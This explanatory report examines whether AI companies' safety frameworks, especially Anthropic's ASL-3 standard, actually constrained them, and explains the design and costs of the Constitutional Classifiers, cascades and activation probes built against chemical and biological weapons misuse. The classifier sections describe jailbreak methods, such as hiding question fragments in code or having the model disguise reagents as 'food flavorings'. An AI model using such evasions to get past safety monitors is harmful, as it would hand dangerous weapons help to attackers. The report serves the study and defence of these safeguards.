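# AI safety framework requirements that led to new safeguards: the ASL-3 case and others

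## What would show that a safety requirement held?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company publishes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it must have in place once a model has one of them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The companies are concerned about abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or automating attacks on critical infrastructure. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. That September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December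 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

People disagree about whether a safety framework constrains the company that wrote it. Critics think companies lower requirements that become hard to meet. Defenders point to safeguards that companies built because a framework required them.

### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early primer, gives the common form of these commitments: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the model, which is the sacrifice the commitment requires. In the primer's worked example, a developer that cannot yet protect a model able to coach someone through making a weapon of mass destruction should not release or even store that model.

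The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One threshold in the 2025 RSP was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the ability to meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

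To settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a company would have to give amateurs the model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, which no company can do. Companies instead use written questions on biology and chemistry, or more expensive laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in. A model that fails the easy tests is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be above it. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of the RSP, reported that its models had reached this point of uncertainty in biology and that it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

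The "then" half usually covers two routes by which a dangerous ability could reach the wrong person. One is the product itself. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, ways of wording or staging a request so that the model answers anyway. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal only if the answers are also detailed and accurate. An attacker who has one doesn't need a new trick for every step of a long project. A common defence is a classifier, a model that reads another model's prompts or answers and flags or blocks prohibited content. Classifiers also produce false positives, such as blocking a student's innocent question about vaccines. This limits how strict a classifier can be, because one that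 blocked everything would prevent misuse but make the product useless.

The other route is theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without a classifier and retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests. As METR points out, safeguards on the product protect nobody once the weights are stolen. Most frameworks combine these safeguards with protection against theft.

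Companies test a safeguard by asking people to try to defeat it, which is called red-teaming. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, the red team certifies a safeguard only if the team itself has failed to get dangerous help from the model. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each serious jailbreak they report.

### Who can change the text

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". It was the ninth version in under three years, going by the list in METR's *Published company policies*.

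The company that writes a framework generally also tests the model, judges the result and can amend the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company accountable. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect and log the differences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to reviews at least once a year. Magic, a company that develops coding models, reserves the right to raise its threshold if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all twelve had provisions for updating the text, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

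California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. But the California law lets developers set their own thresholds, and Anthropic addresses legal duties that go beyond the RSP in separate documents, so Anthropic still largely decides what the RSP contains.

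A good reason for keeping the text open to revision is that a company will get some details wrong when it promises safeguards for models it has not yet built. Holding it to every detail could mean putting effort into the wrong protection. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

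### The charge and the reply

Critics object to this same openness. A company can make a requirement as strict as it likes when it won't have to meet it for years. If a model then approaches the threshold and the promised safeguards turn out to be slow, expensive or perhaps impossible, the company can rewrite the requirement to match what it can do and truthfully report that it has complied.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), gives an early example of a changed requirement. In its 2023 RSP, Anthropic sorted safeguards into numbered levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, known as ASL-3. When the company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy described level 4 only in outline, without the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. Anthropic answered that an October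 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 text and that it had a defined process for making changes. Lovely found the deletion of the original promise discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from the version history, but not in the history itself.

The criticism broadened in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the RSP with a version that no longer committed it to pause if adequate safeguards were missing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted this among many abandoned commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI developers, says that safety frameworks across the industry "have weak teeth".

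Anthropic says some of its requirements made it build new safeguards. It wrote that the RSP was meant as an "internal forcing function", because staff would hurry to finish certain safeguards if the company could not launch a model without them. Anthropic says this worked for ASL-3, where the need to comply led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued similarly against the advocate Nathan Calvin in an October 2026 exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei listed strong biological safeguards among the steps that had cost Anthropic commercially, and defended the rewritten RSP by saying the company needed flexibility.

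Both sides could be right. A company may build something difficult because its own rule requires it, and later relax a different rule that it sees no way to meet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the 2026 rewrite in roughly this way, with existing safeguards kept but the commitment to stronger future ones weakened. One good example therefore refutes the claim that companies lower every requirement that becomes hard, but it doesn't show how often they do so, or whether they do so where the danger is greatest.

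### Four tests

"The requirement held" contains at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Much of the argument about whether a requirement held comes from treating them as a single claim.

One test is whether the requirement's wording stayed the same between adoption and use. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts, provided the company publishes both. Deciding what a change means is harder. In April 2026, Anthropic made the RSP stricter by letting its Trust request outside review of the company's risk assessments. In October 2024, however, Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had run three days past the three-month limit, and in the same revision extended the limit to six months. It reasoned that rushed testing is poor testing. That may well be correct, but a critic would also have predicted that the company would loosen a limit it had missed.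 Timing helps distinguish these cases, because an amendment made long before anyone knows whether the company can comply deserves less suspicion than one made in the final weeks.

It is hard to show that a requirement caused a company to build a safeguard, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the rule. It might have built the same classifier to reassure customers or satisfy a regulator. The best evidence dates from before the safeguards were in place. In October 2024, seven months before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic published an outline of its planned safeguards, which included real-time classifiers. Even earlier, the company had said that its security and red-teaming staff, among others, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready in time (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer). Statements made afterwards are weaker evidence, because a company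 has an interest in showing that its policy worked. If competitors with no comparable rule built the same safeguards at the same time, the rule probably explains little.

It is often hard to tell whether a finished safeguard satisfied the wording of the requirement, because the wording seldom includes a number. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind asks whether its safeguards have reduced the likelihood of such harm to "an acceptable level". When the company that built the safeguard also decides what is sufficient, it is hard to imagine the safeguard failing. The Future of Life Institute criticised some frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Compliance also depends on coverage. A classifier does not satisfy the rule if the company has not switched it on for some of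 the traffic the rule covers.

A company can meet every word of a badly chosen requirement without preventing the harm the safeguard was meant to stop. A good red-teaming result shows how the safeguard performed against the attacks tested, but attackers learn, so the result may be a poor guide to later attacks. A lack of known incidents is also weak evidence. Few people try to make the weapons these safeguards are meant to prevent, so a useless safeguard could look successful for years.

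An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a company promises in January that it will not release any model able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus until it has a filter that a hired red team cannot beat in 200 hours. By autumn it has such a model. Engineers drop other projects and spend six months on the filter, the red team fails to beat it in 200 hours, and the company releases the model. Three weeks later a hobbyist posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. The requirement's wording did not change, the requirement led the company to build the filter, and the filter met the requirement as written, but it did not stop the harm.

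Suppose instead that the red team gets through the filter at hour 90, and the company lowers the figure in its policy from 200 hours to 80 before release. The old requirement still led to the work, and the filter meets the new one, but the original wording did not hold. If nobody publishes the method, this filter could still protect the public better than the one in the first story, because few would-be attackers will persist for 90 hours. Or suppose the company had bought the filter two years earlier to satisfy an insurer, and it survives all 200 hours. The company kept its promise, but the requirement produced no new safeguard.

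## What did Anthropic's ASL-3 standard require, and when did it take effect?

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which concerns misuse of a model by its users, and a security standard, which concerns theft of its weights. Anthropic set out the first version of both in September 2023, when it expected them to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. It rewrote them in October 2024 and put them into effect on 22 May 2025, with the release of its model Claude Opus 4.

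### The trigger

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force on the day of the release, required both parts of ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To judge whether a model has crossed this threshold, called CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same person could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attacker has money, up to a year and no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic concedes the comparison is hard in practice.

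The policy defines the threshold in two slightly different ways. In the main table, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. In the appendix, help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one is enough. A model that could help only with production would therefore cross the threshold under the appendix but perhaps not under the table. Anthropic quoted the appendix's wider wording in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report it published when it activated the standard.

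The 2023 trigger was broader, applying to any model that would substantially increase the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also applied to any model that passed half of a set of tests for surviving and copying itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic removed self-copying as a trigger, because it no longer thought the early stages of that ability called for ASL-3, and put cyberattacks on a list for further study. It also added a threshold for automating AI research, but this required only the security standard, which left CBRN weapons as the only trigger for the deployment standard.

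To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the Capability Threshold. If it couldn't, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that this uncertainty could last for a substantial period.

### The deployment standard and its revisions

The central requirement is that safeguards make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The word "persistent" sets a fairly high bar, because the safeguards must stop people who keep trying, not just casual users. Anthropic must meet seven criteria to show this. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced these criteria, replacing a more detailed list from 2023.

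| Criterion | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | No separate deployment clause | Make a "compelling case" that Anthropic has mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | New |
| Defence in depth | Train the model to refuse, and add classifiers or similar tools | Build several layers, each able to catch what passed the previous ones | Vaguer about tools |
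| Red-teaming | World-class experts must fail to get help that significantly enables catastrophe; Anthropic expects many dozens of hours per topic | Show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get greatly useful help consistently | Looser and vaguer |
| Rapid remediation | Patch known weaknesses promptly, for example in half the time that harm would take | Find and fix breaches before they meaningfully help an attacker | Stricter on detection, vaguer on time |
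| Monitoring | Keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days | State in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk; keep any "necessary" logs | Stricter on evidence, looser on logs |
| Trusted users | Give a few vetted users access to riskier abilities with "sufficient oversight" | Set criteria for access and show that other controls give equal assurance | Stricter |
| Third-party environments | Bind distribution partners by contract to the same or similar measures | Document how models on partners' systems meet the other criteria | Slightly stricter |

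The red-teaming requirement changed the most. When Anthropic (2023) announced the original policy, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when world-class experts attacked it. From October 2024, Anthropic had to consider only attackers with realistic access and resources, and would measure the help they got from the model against "other available tools". In 2023 it had excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, reasoning that a dangerous rival model doesn't make one's own acceptable. The newer red-teaming clause does not exclude them, although the CBRN-3 threshold still uses the resources of 2023 as its baseline.

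In a footnote to the same clause, Anthropic declines to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass-fail criteria. It says a sensible pass mark depends on how well it monitors the system and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. That makes sense as engineering, because a company that patches a jailbreak in a day can tolerate more of them than one that takes a month. But without a pass mark, outsiders cannot easily say that a safeguard has failed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the measures are sufficient, and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic can't show that the measures are sufficient, it must restrict deployment.

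Anthropic weakened or dropped some of its 2023 commitments. It had promised to run automated detection on its own staff's use of an ASL-3 model and to keep logs of all internal use for 30 days. The rewritten policy replaced these with a less specific requirement for access controls and monitoring. It no longer required red-teaming for help with cyberattacks, or an exchange of red-teaming results with other AI companies. It also stopped naming classifiers, so the ones Anthropic launched in May 2025 met a general rule that it could in principle have met by other means.

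Anthropic also widened the exception that lets it weaken the policy. In 2023 it envisioned substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state, and only in consultation with governments. Later versions let it lower the required safeguards if another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections, and this creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own contribution, and press the US government to act.

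The company described the new criteria as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", which would let it adapt as it learned more. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on the change, accepts that it is hard to choose the right safeguards so far ahead, but the commentator thought the policy failed the "LeCun test". This is an informal test of whether a policy would still work at a company whose leaders did not take the danger seriously, and it is named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical about catastrophic risk. General criteria depend heavily on whoever applies them, and the commentator wanted strong outside auditing. A critic from SaferAI, a nonprofit, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. The commentator agreed about the deployment standard but denied that the old policy had been precise either.

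Versions 2.1 and 2.2 repeated the deployment criteria word for word, so Anthropic had settled that wording seven months before applying it. This counts against the suspicion that it weakened the deployment standard at the last minute, though version 2.2, issued eight days before the activation, did exclude some insiders from the security standard. However, Anthropic already knew roughly what it was building when it wrote the deployment criteria, because it published its plans on the same day.

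### The lapses admitted in October 2024

Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy alongside the rewrite. It admitted to three lapses besides the evaluations that ran three days late. It had replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to leave the safety margin the 2023 policy called for, equivalent to a sixfold increase in the resources used to train a model. It judged the risk from all four lapses to be minimal.

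Anthropic responded to three of them by changing the policy's text. It doubled the evaluation interval to six months, clarified the rule on autonomy tasks and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. It said it could not yet estimate such margins with confidence. To address the weak testing techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically. These changes affected how soon the company would notice that a model needed to meet the deployment criteria, but not the criteria themselves.

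The policy still called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as computing power. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* found a six-month gap between tests acceptable for the time being but worried that, if progress sped up, a company could release a final model based on tests that were months old. It also noted that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether the six months were up, so the gap could grow longer. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did commit the company to testing at least every six months. The gap was not an issue for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic tested the model before releasing it.

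### The plans and what followed

The plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 were explicitly "non-binding". They described four layers of protection against misuse:

- access controls, under which vetted partners could use a model with adjusted safeguards
- classifiers that would check prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring after the event, perhaps with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one
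- a rapid-response process for finding new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them

Anthropic's May 2025 announcement included all four. The main addition was work with specialist firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. In the activation report, Anthropic matched its measures to each of the seven criteria but mostly just listed activities. The whole entry for threat modelling is "expert engagements". Anthropic argued at greater length in a separate safeguards report that the measures met the standard.

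For rapid remediation, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the threat. That is much less than the year an attacker has under the CBRN-3 definition, but long enough for a user to collect a great many answers before the fix.

However, Anthropic had narrowed the coverage. The October plans concerned all CBRN weapons, and the May 2025 announcement described classifiers that block harmful CBRN information. But according to a footnote in the longer report, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the other types. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic still relied on training the model to refuse, which was already part of ASL-2.

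The new measures also focused on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said in its announcement that they did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Biosecurity specialists had advised the company that making such a weapon is a long process that often fails, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. This focus fits the red-teaming criterion, which requires that attackers be unlikely to get dangerous help "consistently".

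### The activation of May 2025

Anthropic had released its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 in February 2025. That model had improved somewhat on stand-in tests for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it, which would give the company time to refine the safeguards before they became compulsory.

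The next model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the CBRN tests and did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that a user could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

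Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It called the activation of ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional", continued testing and reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2.

Going by the policy's wording, using ASL-3 for Opus 4 was closer to an obligation, although Anthropic presented it as caution that the policy allowed. Once Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as though it were above it. Releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken the rule even if the model had later turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had written the requirement to cover cases of doubt, so acting before it had proof still counts as applying the requirement.

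Activating the standard early also benefited Anthropic. Testing takes longer as models approach the threshold, and the company acknowledged that switching to the higher standard in advance "simplifies model releases". Because the safeguards were finished, Anthropic could launch Opus 4 before determining whether the model had reached the threshold. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would have done if it had a valuable model but the safeguards were unfinished.

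The activation also doesn't show whether Opus 4 reached the CBRN-3 threshold, only that Anthropic could no longer rule this out with its tests. The company still described the evidence on biology as uncertain when it rewrote the policy in 2026. So nobody can use Opus 4 to check whether Anthropic set the threshold at the right level, or to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevented.

### The promise to define ASL-4

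Garrison Lovely complained that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in time. Whether he is right depends partly on what the company promised, and its 2023 statements differ. In its outline of the original policy, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In the detailed commitments, it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and tests for their warning signs before it continued training any model that had set off the ASL-3 tests. In the announcement, it said it would also write the ASL-4 "measures", meaning the safeguards, before reaching ASL-3.

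Anthropic had done some of this by May 2025. In March, version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It provisionally defined this as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, but it had left the ASL-4 safeguards to be specified in "a future update". It also had not fixed the warning-sign tests in advance. It had dropped that practice in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

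After Lovely's article appeared, Anthropic correctly added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had earlier replied that the October 2024 revision superseded the promise. That defence is weaker, because in that revision (version 2.0) Anthropic still promised to add those thresholds and to test any ASL-3 model against them before deployment. The changelog in version 2.2 dates the decision "not to maintain" the original commitment to 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic explained there that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into numbered levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

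One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had not confirmed that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The 2023 wording gives that defence little support because it tied the deadline to the ASL-3 warning tests, which Anthropic had designed to be triggered before a model became dangerous. By May 2025, the company could no longer rule out the danger.

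The timing also looks worse than it does for the deployment criteria. By the end of March 2025, Anthropic had acknowledged that its next models might need ASL-3, so it withdrew the promise when the deadline was probably close. The immediate risk was small, because Anthropic had a CBRN-4 threshold and checked Opus 4 against it. But Anthropic had not described the ASL-4 safeguards, so outsiders could not see what it had to build next.

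## What was built to block misuse, and how does it work?

To satisfy the deployment standard, Anthropic relied mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, which cut off a conversation if it turns to making weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* a few months before Claude Opus 4 came out, and described the work as part of the company's RSP commitments. Training Claude to refuse had been a weak defence. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when the company wrote the standard.

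A separate classifier performs only one task, and engineers can retrain it without changing the model it guards. But it has to run on every conversation, nearly all of them harmless, so even small amounts of extra computation and disruption to users add up. Much of the engineering since 2025 has gone into reducing both.

### The first version

The design starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons forbids acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, listing common medicines and describing household chemicals. The permitted list is essential for keeping down false positives, because the classifier has to learn to tell dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. If a new threat appears, the team edits the constitution and generates new training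 data from it.

To turn the constitution into training examples, the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. The model writes questions across all the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks or combining these methods. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it for new ones, including attacks that span several turns of conversation. They then add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

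The researchers first tried giving an ordinary model written instructions to act as the classifier, then switched to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned classifier can be smaller and cheaper, and the team can train away a specific weakness once someone finds it.

The system uses two fine-tuned classifiers. The input classifier blocks user prompts that look harmful. It also blocks prompts that set up a code with the model, because a coded answer might look innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt.

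The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chat products show each token as it appears. Holding back the whole answer for checking would make the product feel slow, so the classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

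Training such a classifier is difficult because each example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. The researchers trained the classifier to predict that label from every partial answer. Scoring each position separately makes training stable but doesn't match real use, where a stop is final. Scoring by the highest estimate so far does match real use, but then only one position in each answer contributes to the learning, and training can go badly. The researchers suggested starting with separate scores and shifting gradually to the highest estimate so far.

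The software around the classifier can also fail. In early testing, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

The first prototype, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was hard to get around but refused far too many ordinary requests. The team then trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, to block information about chemical weapons. These raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

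An extra 0.38 percentage points is about one more refusal in every 260 requests, or 3,800 more a day for a service that handles a million. Hardly any of those refused requests would come from people making weapons. Sharma and colleagues thought the system could be deployed despite both drawbacks. A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers wrote that these drawbacks had limited the system's viability.

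The biological classifiers that Anthropic launched in May 2025 were smaller than the ones it had tested most heavily and were designed to produce fewer false positives, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to get past. Anthropic has also built a nuclear classifier with government expertise. In Anthropic's test on synthetic conversations, the nuclear classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations are messier, so this is probably a best case.

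### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Splitting the work between the two classifiers left a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two types of attack that got past the first design.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into fragments and hides them in something harmless. In one example, the user scatters the words of the question among the functions of a computer program, so the input looks like odd code to the input classifier. The user then tells the model to put the words together and answer with brackets between the letters.

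In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. For instance, attackers had Claude answer in riddles or refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The output classifier never saw the prompt, so it could not identify what the flavorings stood for.

Disguises of this kind make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers tried two of the attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

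The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens alongside the prompt. Talk of flavourings is much more suspicious when the classifier can also see the prompt that defines the code. Fragments of a question are also easier to spot once the model starts joining them, because the result often resembles the ciphers that classifiers learn to block. The researchers ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without any new training.

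However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers, because a model the size of Haiku now had to process every answer instead of a smaller one.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and even a fairly crude classifier can recognize that. The researchers therefore put a small classifier (stage one) in front of the large one (stage two). Stage one checks everything and passes anything suspicious to stage two, which makes the decision. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager. A flag from stage one leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate frequent false alarms from stage one.

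The saving is easy to work out. Suppose stage two costs 1 unit per exchange, stage one costs 1/3 of a unit, and stage one passes on 10% of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

which is less than half the cost of running stage two on everything. Stage one accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%.

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built had roughly these proportions, and its second stage was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Updating the large classifier and the software around it gave a threefold saving without any first stage, so the staged arrangement, known as a cascade, accounts for a further factor of about 1.8. The proportions in the example would give 2.3, so the real ones must have been a little less favourable.

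In a cascade, stage two checks only what stage one flags, so it cannot catch an attack that stage one misses. The team therefore set stage one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own red-teaming records, and accepted the resulting false alarms.

In this example, stage one accounts for most of the remaining compute, so the next large reduction would have to come from there. If stage one passed on 5% of the traffic instead of 10%, the total would drop only from 0.43 to 0.38. If stage one used no compute, the total would drop to 0.10.

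### Probes on the model's own activations

A nearly free first stage is possible because the guarded model has already done most of the work. To produce each token, a language model passes the text through many layers of computation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. These reflect much of what the model has worked out about the text, often including whether it is about something dangerous. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads the activations directly. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

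p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

ψ(t) stands for the activations at token t, W for the learned weights and b for a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is the logit, written z(t) below. A logit above zero means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not.

The researchers calculated how little computation this takes for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

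Anthropic's May 2025 report had already listed classifiers run on a model's internals as an option if jailbreaks became too easy to find. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The 2026 probe did much better, almost matching the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It worked best when it read all of the model's layers.

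The researchers changed the training in two ways to get there. One change was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Without averaging, a single unusual token could block a harmless answer. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have −2 each. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all sixteen is about −1.4, which gives 20%. An answer that describes how to make a weapon keeps producing high logits, so its average rises and stays high. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number per conversation.

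The other change addresses the problem that each label covers a whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory glassware, after which one explains how to make a nerve agent and is labeled "harmful", while the other stays harmless. Ordinary training pushes the probe to classify the shared paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. If the two cases are equally common, the probe learns to assign that paragraph a 50% probability of being harmful.

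The team's solution was to give each position a different weight in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ w(t) × error(t), where w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The error at each position measures how far the predicted probability is from the label. The denominator sums over all positions s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor positions with the highest averaged logits, and the researchers set it to 1. With averaged logits of −4, −4, 0 and 3 at four positions, the last position gets 95% of the weight, and the first two get less than 0.1% each.

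This means the probe can rate the paragraph about glassware as harmless without penalty, even when the answer turns dangerous later. It also means that one confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets nearly all the weight, and so a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single flag ends the answer. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

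### The combined system and its costs

In the production system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines both logits, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The researchers found that the probe and classifier make fairly different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do, even though they trained both on the same data. This is probably because the classifier works from the text, while the probe works from the guarded model's internal representation of it.

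Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the next stage. In the earlier example, a first stage that added no compute and passed on 5.5% of exchanges would bring the total to 0.055 units of compute per exchange, about an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. The team also measured an eightfold reduction.

| System | Computation (first-generation pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
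|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize a 40-fold reduction in computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%. Both figures are accurate, but the baselines make the new system look better than it is.

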